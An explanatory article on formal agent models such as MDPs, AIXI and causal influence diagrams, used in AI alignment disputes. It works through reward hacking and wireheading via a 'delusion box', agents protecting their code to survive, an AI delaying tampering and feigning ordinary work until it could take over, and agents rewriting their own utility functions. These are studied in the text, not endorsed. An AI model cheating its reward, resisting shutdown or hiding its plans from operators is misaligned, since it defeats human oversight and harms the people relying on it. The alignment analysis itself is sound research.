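# Fully specified agent models as tools for settling alignment disagreements

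## What does it mean to specify an agent completely?

A fully specified agent model is a mathematical description of a decision-maker that fixes its beliefs, its objective, the rule by which it chooses, and the environments it might face, so that a reader can deduce what the agent would do without building it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, use these models to argue about whether machines that nobody can build yet would take over their own reward signal, resist shutdown, or gather power. They hope that a dispute about a defined agent will be easier to settle than one about "advanced AI" in general.

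Two people can argue at length about whether a smart enough machine will cheat without noticing that they have different machines in mind. Before either can say whether the claim is true, they have to agree on the environment, including whether there is a way to cheat and what happens afterwards. They also have to agree on the machine's beliefs, since a machine that doesn't know about a loophole won't use it on purpose. The objective matters too, because whether cheating helps the machine depends on whether its score counts cheating as success or failure. Finally, they have to agree on the decision rule, and the words "smart enough" contain a hidden assumption about it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that an analyst can predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, without knowing how it works inside, by assuming that it is "smart enough" to do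 whatever helps it attain its goals. A machine that copies an honest human worker doesn't fit that assumption, however skilled it is.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Hutter (2003) gives very general definitions in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent is a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an ordinary observation (such as a camera image) and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history so far. The return is the sum of the rewards over the agent's lifetime. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Many models also discount the future, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0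 and 1.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person has to choose the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour. So the reward the agent receives, the observed reward, can differ from the reward that would reflect what the designers want, the intended reward.

A utility function is a more general way to write down an objective. It assigns a number to a whole history instead of adding up rewards step by step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem that an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function exactly when they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two prospects. Its preferences never form a cycle. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it still does when each has the same chance of being swapped for chocolate.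 And for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

### A machine with two choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simple model that lets a modeller quantify all of this. It has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels and gets its reward from a counter. The machine is either on or off. Each day it is on, it can either work, which earns 1 point and leaves it on, or cheat by tripping the counter, which earns 3 points. If it cheats, the operator notices with probability *p* and switches it off for good, after which it earns nothing. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. An MDP like this one always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in the same state, so we only need to compare working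 every day with cheating every day. Working every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Cheating every day is worth V = 3 + 0.9(1 − *p*)V. If the operator catches half of all cheats, V is 3/0.55, or about 5.5, so the optimal policy is to work.

| What the modeller fixes | Value of working | Value of cheating | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator catches half of cheats, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 5.5 | Work |
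| Operator catches one in ten, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 15.8 | Cheat |
| Operator catches half, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Cheat |
| Operator catches half, γ = 0.9, reward counts only sorted parcels | 10 | 0 | Work |

The machine finds the best policy in every row, and the other entries determine whether that policy is to cheat. With the original rewards, cheating and working are equally good when *p* = 2(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 22% at γ = 0.9. The machine cheats if *p* is below that threshold and works if it is above.

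An MDP usually assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. If the agent doesn't, the modeller has to specify the agent's beliefs separately from those probabilities. For example, if a machine believes the operator catches one cheat in ten, but the operator actually catches half, the machine will cheat, expecting 15.8 points but getting 5.5 on average.

### AIXI in one line

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an agent for the case where nobody can say in advance what the environment is. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action rule in one line:

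$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that represents one guess about how the environment works. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given *q* and a list of actions, *U* prints the observations (*o*) and rewards (*r*) that would follow if *q* were the true environment. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the observations and rewards in the equation, including those the agent has already received. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that don't match what it has seen.

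Each surviving program *q* has the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. This weighting is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which formalizes the old advice to prefer simple explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the result to an ideal scientist who starts with every hypothesis and narrows them down.

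The square bracket holds the objective, which is the total reward from the current cycle *k* to the end of the agent's life at cycle *m*. The alternating max and Σ signs describe the planning: each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point, given what has come before. Hutter compares this to how a chess program looks ahead, although a chess program assumes the worst reply, while AIXI averages over the possible replies. The argmax returns the best action itself instead of its score.

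The AIXI equation contains all four ingredients. The environments are all the programs, the beliefs are the weights on those programs, the objective is the bracketed sum of rewards, and the decision rule is the alternation between maximizing over actions and summing over percepts. Hutter calls AIXI complete for this reason. Bayesian statistics, by contrast, leaves open which prior to start from.

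The specification still has a gap, because the length of a program depends on the language, and so on the choice of *U*. For predicting a sequence this hardly matters, since switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, they construct a *U* that puts heavy weight on an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent never deviates, so it never gathers evidence that the punishment isn't real. If the policy is worth more than 0.01, on a scale where the maximum is 1, their construction can keep the apparent value of any other action below 0.01. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is some *U* under which AIXI would follow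 it.

Such machines are arguably contrived, and Leike and Hutter say as much about another of their constructions, but there is no agreed account of what makes a universal machine natural. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent and repeats the warning that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. So the claim that "AIXI would do such-and-such" is incomplete until someone names a *U* or proves it for every *U*.

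The instruction to maximise can fail as well. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent with two actions earns something only the first time it takes action 1, and the amount is 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. It earns 0.9 if it first takes action 1 at step 10, and 0.99 if it waits until step 100. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no optimal policy exists even though the objective is well defined. The paper's version of AIXI, which replaces reward with a general utility function, avoids this problem by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

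### What each degree of completeness can prove

AIXI and the theorems about it cover an enormous range of environments, but that generality means nobody can run AIXI to check the theorems. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that by default AIXI is not even limit-computable, so no program, however long it runs, is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best can be limit-computable, given the right definition of expected return. Generality can also make a theorem less informative than it looks. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments.

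A finite MDP is at the other end. A computer can solve it exactly and efficiently, and the solution includes numbers, like the 22% above. But the solution holds only for that one small world, and applying it to anything else requires a separate argument that the two are similar. When the environment is known and everything is finite, one can find the best agent by checking every possible behaviour, and Hutter (2003) remarked that the unrealistic assumption of a known environment had made the whole problem trivial. If the agent sees only part of the state, however, planning over an unlimited future becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

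A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for decisions, chance events and utilities, but no numbers. Arrows show what causes what, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive as a reason for an agent to control some variable as a means to its goal. It gives a theorem for graphs with a single decision: the graph *admits* this incentive on a variable X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. The graph alone can therefore rule out the incentive for every choice of numbers, but it can't show that the agent has one, only that it might.

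Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate those opinions. They then change the objective to the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the influenced opinions, and so removes the incentive. They acknowledge that the repair depends on the prediction model being free of the same influence, that the method needs the causal arrows to be right, and that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. For the parcel machine, a diagram would show that tripping the counter is a route to reward, but not whether the operator's detection rate is above or below 22%.

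The least complete form is prose with numbered assumptions. An author might write: (1) the machine plans to maximise its expected reward; (2) it knows that it can trip the counter; (3) the extra reward outweighs the risk; therefore it cheats. The conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and most of the dispute is about the third assumption. Still, numbering the assumptions lets a critic name the one they reject.

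Authors often mix these forms. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) define an algorithm mathematically, place it in a sealed room with a human operator, and end each episode when the operator opens the door. The agent cares only about reward within the current episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to help it. The algorithm is fully defined, but whether a real room would keep information in depends on how it is built, and the paper's first numbered assumption is that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

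### Training is not writing down a rule

Nobody writes down a decision rule when they train a neural network. Developers choose a network with many adjustable numbers, called weights, along with data or tasks and a way of scoring the output. A training algorithm then runs the network repeatedly and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The product is a trained policy, a set of weights that turns inputs into outputs. AIXI's decision rule includes reward explicitly, and the agent calculates with it at every choice. Training uses reward to adjust the weights, and the finished network may or may not contain anything that estimates future reward and acts on the estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, calls it an open question how far models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning come to make decisions of this kind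 implicitly. The report does find a link in prediction, since training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method. That would connect a network to AIXI's beliefs but wouldn't supply an objective or a decision rule.

### The original case for the method

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) justified studying an agent that nobody can build by comparing it to "exploratory engineering". This is Eric Drexler's name for working out what known physical law permits before anyone has the tools to make it. Richard Feynman, for example, argued in 1959 that physics allowed an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and specialists in astronautics analysed spaceflight before Sputnik. Muehlhauser and Hibbard observed that testing and formal verification work only on particular systems that already exist, and they wanted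 to predict the hazards of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical structure. AIXI appealed to them as the first model of general intelligence "so completely and formally specified" that one could make formal arguments about hypothetical agents.

They nevertheless excluded the original AIXI from their own programme. It is uncomputable, so nobody could ever build it, and they turned to computable variants that assume an environment with a finite amount of information. The exclusion is consistent, but it means they did not propose to study the agent they had praised. The analogy with physics is also loose, because a theorem about reward maximisers applies only to machines that maximise reward, whereas gravity affects every rocket. Muehlhauser and Hibbard partly allowed for this by granting that the models might never lead to useful designs and comparing them to the theoretical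 models Butler Lampson used to identify the "confinement problem" in computer security in 1973.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that "future AI" is an informal concept, and that unless researchers replace it with a well-defined algorithm, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". They admitted that their own algorithm was nowhere near practical, but hoped that its safety features would carry over to something practical.

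An Alignment Forum entry on *unbounded analysis*, the study of programs that would need impossible amounts of computing power, makes the argument using the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run it, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what kind of work chess required. The entry recommends asking "Can I write code yet?" about any philosophical idea, and it describes two ways the method can go wrong. A theorist can use a symbol for "the ideal goodness of a move" without ever saying how to compute it. Or the theorist can simplify away the thing that was confusing, and a paper that was too easy to write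 is one warning sign of this mistake.

### Four ways a dispute can become more tractable

The simplest kind of progress is a proof or a refutation. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI was limit-computable, but three years later Leike and Hutter settled the question by proving that AIXI is not limit-computable under its standard definition.

A formal model can also expose a hidden premise. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues replaced each phrase of this claim with an explicit assumption. If the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough for the hypothesis to hold. If the reward may depend only on the latest experience, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the hypothesis also needs a fifth condition, which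 limits how much delay may matter. In its simplest version, an agent that faces two equally likely futures must be indifferent to which one is delayed by a step, even if it strongly prefers one of them.

The result was neither a yes nor a no, but it made the dispute more precise. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis "axiomatically settled" and uses the five conditions to identify where evolution's kind of goal-directedness differs. The word "goal" needed defining too. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if a goal is just a desired fixed behaviour, the hypothesis is trivially true, because you can assign a reward of +1 to the desired action and −1 to anything else. By that standard, a great many machines maximise some reward, so calling one a reward maximiser tells you very little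 about what it will do.

Sometimes the model leaves the question open but reduces it to a measurable quantity. Two people who accept the parcel model need to find the operator's detection rate, or the machine's estimate of it, instead of arguing about whether clever machines are honest by nature. They can measure the detection rate by testing the operator.

Someone may also change their mind. This is the hardest outcome to establish, because a theorem can be correct without changing anyone's view, so the evidence has to come from what people write afterwards. Hutter's papers contain an example. In 2012 he described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". In 2015 he and Leike called it "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine), and wrote that their results undermined all of its existing optimality properties. This is about as favourable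 a case for a change of mind as one could find, since the disagreement was purely mathematical and Hutter co-authored the proof.

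## Will an agent that maximises reward seize its own reward signal?

The only goal in AIXI's equation is the bracketed sum of rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded from this that AIXI would take control of whatever delivers its reward. Its designers might intend the reward as a sign of good work, but the equation includes only the number AIXI receives. Researchers use the term "wireheading" for an agent taking control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains.

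Yudkowsky valued AIXI as a test case. In 2003 he asked Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, to accept that if he couldn't spot a fatal flaw in AIXI, he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI. Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI, and that missing a danger in it would be little evidence of whether his team would miss one in their own system, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky replied that whenever he pointed out a flaw in an informal design, its designer could promise that some future feature would fix it, but that nobody could do this with AIXI because its definition was already complete.

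In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly if there was nobody to manipulate. But he expected AIXI to resist hacking because it was unlikely to help it survive, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. In his 2012 overview he again thought AIXI would probably not do it, "since long-term reward would be small (death)". That year Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever having said so, and called these mainly open questions.

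Hutter and Yudkowsky had the same agent in mind, but neither had specified the environment, in particular whether the agent would keep receiving reward after seizing its reward signal. In the parcel-sorting example, working is the better policy when the operator catches half of all cheats, so Hutter's reasoning holds. If the operator never catches a cheat, cheating earns 3 points a day forever, which is worth 30 compared with 10 for working, and Yudkowsky's conclusion follows.

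### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an environment in which this question has an answer. It consists of an inner environment, which is the ordinary world where tasks get done, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent's sensors. The box runs any program the agent gives it, and the program can replace each incoming observation with a different one. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has one part for the box and another for the inner environment.

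The inner environment can't read the program in the box, so it can't punish the agent for using it. The agent also can't die at this stage. These two stipulations remove Hutter's reason for expecting restraint. Ring and Orseau justify the box by arguing that any real-world agent will probably have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

They then compare four agents that plan like AIXI and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh future steps.

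| Agent | Utility at a given step | Future steps that count | Uses the box constantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number of steps, all equally | Yes |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its observations show the goal achieved, otherwise 0 | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it correctly predicted its latest input, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of steps, all equally | Yes |
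| Knowledge seeker | Minus the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history | One step, a fixed distance ahead | No |

AIXI is the reward seeker whose prior weights programs by length. A reward seeker programs the box to report a reward of 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. A goal seeker programs it to produce the observations that would signal success. Suppose the real goal takes ten steps to reach, while the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success takes three. Ring and Orseau's argument implies that the goal seeker will use the box if it assigns the box's existence a probability above 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. The prediction seeker uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, because it might fail to predict real observations.

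The knowledge seeker gains only when an observation rules out an environment it had considered possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it scripted itself, so it would stop gaining if it used the box all the time. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

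They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. But it is designed only to seek knowledge, and nothing in its utility function gives it a reason to do useful work or to be careful with the people it learns about.

### How sure the reward seeker has to be

Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it.

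If the agent tries to use the box, it gets the maximum reward of 1 when the box exists. The low estimate counts nothing for the case where it doesn't, so trying is worth at least *P*. If the agent doesn't try, it gets *r* when the box exists, and the high estimate assumes that it gets the full reward of 1 when there is no box. Not trying is therefore worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which equals 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). The agent is certain to prefer the box when the low estimate exceeds the high one:

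$$P > 1 - P(1-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(2-r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Expected reward without the box, *r* | Uses the box at the latest when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*) | Threshold if honest work pays *r* whether or not the box exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An agent that expects nothing from honest work will use the box once it thinks the box more likely than not to exist. An agent that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. These thresholds are upper limits, because they rest on an odd assumption that favours honest work, namely that it earns the maximum exactly when there is no box. The last column instead assumes that honest work earns *r* in either case and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. The agent then switches as soon as *P* exceeds *r*. On either calculation, designers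 can make the agent more reluctant to use the box by rewarding honest work well, but if it becomes certain that the box exists, it will have a reason to use it unless honest work earns the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box, with *P* at whatever level the argument requires. Leike and Hutter's later work on bad priors shows that this assumption matters, since AIXI with an unfortunate choice of universal machine may never explore, and would then never find the box. The result is therefore that a reward seeker will use the box if it is confident enough in it. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they gave proofs where they could.

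### An agent that can die

Ring and Orseau also consider the comparison with drug use. They point out that the reward seeker, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and still receives information about the world, because it falsifies only the reward. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the real world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what happens to human drug users.

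In the second half of the paper, the agents become mortal. The agent's code sits inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward seeker with a delusion box can behave exactly like this survival agent.

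While its code is intact, the reward seeker programs the box to report a reward of 1. If the environment overwrites the code, the replacement program makes the box report 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 at exactly the steps when its code is intact. It has the same utility function as the survival agent and looks equally far ahead, so the best behaviour is the same for both.

The argument needs some special conditions. The environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the box's output to zero. The agent must be able to falsify its reward without losing any information from the inner environment, and it must already know the true environment. The simpleton is essential because if the replacement program left the box's output at 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing by being overwritten and would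 have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that real reward-seeking agents would behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", but that is an extrapolation from the special case.

For the other agents, staying alive can conflict with using the box. A prediction seeker needs real observations to notice threats, but these lead to prediction errors. A goal seeker might first reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

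The survival result still undercuts Hutter's reply. He had assumed that an agent must choose between hacking its reward and staying alive. A mortal reward seeker with a delusion box has a reason to do both, since the box provides the reward and the agent must survive to keep receiving it. Cohen and colleagues, a team that included Hutter, later treated a similar outcome as a problem to prevent through design. They wrote that a reinforcement learner could intervene in the provision of its own reward if it first took over the world and neutralised the people who could threaten it.

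*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI would have to delay tampering until it had a workable plan to take over, because operators who discovered the tampering might shut it down. Until then, it might earn ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. The paper calls this scenario speculative, and it requires much more of the agent than the delusion box does. The agent has to understand its operators, have a takeover plan, and value distant rewards enough to make waiting worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.5, the parcel machine cheats at once, even though the operator catches half of all cheats.

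### Agents that value something other than the signal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about its own utility function and learns about it from experience. As the post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates on its history of actions and observations. To evaluate an action *a*, it goes through every possible future history *h* and scores each one by the utility functions that would seem likely if that history came to pass:

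$$V(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

This agent treats a high number arriving at a sensor as, at most, evidence about what is valuable. A computer running this formula still calculates a score and maximises it, but that does not make it a reward maximiser, because it uses the score only to rank plans. It gives a low rank to a plan to make the scoring program print a higher number, unless the utility functions themselves favour that outcome.

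The weak point is *P*(*U* | *h*), the rule for learning values from evidence. The agent can affect the evidence through its actions, so it may have a reason to collect evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011; journal version 2012) defines utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of over its inputs. Hibbard explains the idea with his own version of the drug analogy. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now.

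Hutter gave a different reason. His agent refuses the drug because it would lose reward later. That reason wouldn't apply to a drug that gave permanent bliss without harming health or lifespan, but Hibbard would still refuse it because of what it would do to his relationships. The delusion box works like such a drug.

Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but answers that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that somebody also has to write the utility function by hand, which may be feasible for winning at chess but is much harder for a goal like making humans happy. The function also has to refer to the agent's internal representation of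 the world, which designers may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network.

### Learning from reward without chasing it

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could steer with rewards but that had no incentive to wirehead. In their model, a "principal", such as a chess referee, looks at the state of the world and issues a reward. The agent sees only what its sensor reports, which may differ from the principal's reward if the agent has interfered with the sensor. The agent treats the reported reward as evidence about the principal's utility function.

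An agent that learns its utility function from rewards may still seize its reward signal, as an example from Everitt and Hutter shows. A chess agent can either lose the game or bring about a neutral state, and it is considering two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral state. The correct function, which the agent gives a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss. The other, with a probability of 1/3, assigns +1. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will become certain of the second function, because only that function fits a reward of 1 after a loss. The agent therefore values losing in this way at 1 and the neutral state at 0, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions, their value learner assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward seeker does.

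Their remedy uses two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, predicts what the sensor will report in each state. The second, *C*, predicts what reward the principal's utility function would give that state. The two agree when the sensor is honest. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, *B* gives a report of 1 a probability of 100%, but *C* gives it only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action that might lead to a state where *B* and *C* disagree. They then prove that a permitted action is worth its expected utility, averaged over the possible utility functions according to how likely the agent thought each one beforehand:

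$$V(a)=\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here *s* is a state and *u* is a possible utility function. The reported reward no longer appears in the formula. With an accurate sensor, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral state.

The proof works because a permitted action can't shift the agent's beliefs about the utility function in a direction it can predict. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. The forbidden actions are like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

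Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward seeker always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and under most parameter settings these used only honest sensors.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action is permitted and that *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is uncorrupted, though Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct a suitable *C* reliably. They also assume that the agent won't corrupt its sensor by accident, because the rule permits some forms of delusion. For example, the reward in the neutral chess state is 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to wirehead, but not that wireheading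 never happens, and Everitt and Hutter called their results "a tentative starting point".

### What decides whether these agents wirehead

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the reward seeker and an agent with a fixed utility function have the same beliefs about the effects of their actions, and both choose the best action without error. The reward seeker multiplies each probability by the reported reward, while the other agent multiplies it by the utility of the state, so only the reward seeker has an incentive to wirehead. More intelligence would make the reward seeker better at getting control of its sensor and the other agent better at changing the world. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* makes the corresponding change to AIXI, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that can refer to parts of the environment the agent doesn't observe.

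Whether these agents wirehead depends on what their utility functions are defined over, not on intelligence alone. The deciding factor is whether an agent can raise its expected utility by choosing its own inputs, and this has a definite answer once someone has written down the utility function and the environment. The knowledge seeker's utility is also calculated from its history of inputs, yet it gains nothing from constant delusion. This analysis leaves out other routes to reward, such as changing the reward function itself, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines with causal influence diagrams. It also doesn't show whether trained networks seek reward at all.

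Other writers soon adopted the distinction. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey and Ring and Orseau for the claim that an agent whose only goal is expected reward may wirehead. It sets such agents aside to focus on future systems that value states of affairs. But it also suggests that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect its hardware. That is true of AIXI as Hutter defined it, since AIXI stands outside its environment, but not of Ring and Orseau's mortal reward seeker, whose code is part of the world it plans over and which, under their conditions, does nothing except protect that code.

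## When does an agent change its reward function, and when does it protect it?

An agent with a delusion box falsifies the inputs to its reward function but doesn't change the function. If the function is a program on a computer the agent can access, the agent could also edit the program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. An agent that wants the highest possible score seems to have good reason to type that command.

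The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached the opposite conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by their expected consequences, and its future actions depend on its future utility function. A future self with a different function will usually do worse by the standards of the current one, so the agent avoids making the change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now values. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that a chess robot would resist even an edit that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

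Both arguments are about a capable agent that maximises expected utility, yet they lead to opposite predictions. An example from Omohundro's talk partly explains why. He imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can raise its utility by incrementing the register without playing, but this doesn't work if its utility refers to games won in the world. The same distinction separated Hibbard's agent from a reward seeker. But it doesn't settle the case of the typed command, because the command replaces the utility function itself. To predict what the agent will do, we have to know whether it judges the replacement by the old function or the new one.

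### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. (In another version, the agent chooses its next policy directly.) The agent can keep its current function or switch to any other at any time. They deliberately give the agent more freedom than a real machine would have, because their main result is that a certain kind of agent does itself no harm even with this much freedom.

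The model still leaves two things open about how the agent evaluates a plan. One is which utility function it uses to score future steps. The other is whether it expects its later moves to come from its present policy or from the policy it will have after the change. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\ \text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\ \text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

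Here *t* is the current step, *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, and *u*ₜ is the utility function the agent has at step *t*. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score future steps with their current function. The ignorant agent predicts its future as if it will not change, while the realistic agent predicts how it would act after a change.

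Suppose the chess agent averages 0.5 per step on its original utility function when it plays properly and 0.1 when it plays at random, and let γ be 0.9. If the function never changes, all three agents expect 0.5 × 10, or 5. Now suppose the agent makes one proper move and switches to the function that always returns 1. Every move then scores the same, so it plays at random from the next step on. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10), or 1.4, by the original function.

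| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its function | Value it expects if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its function |

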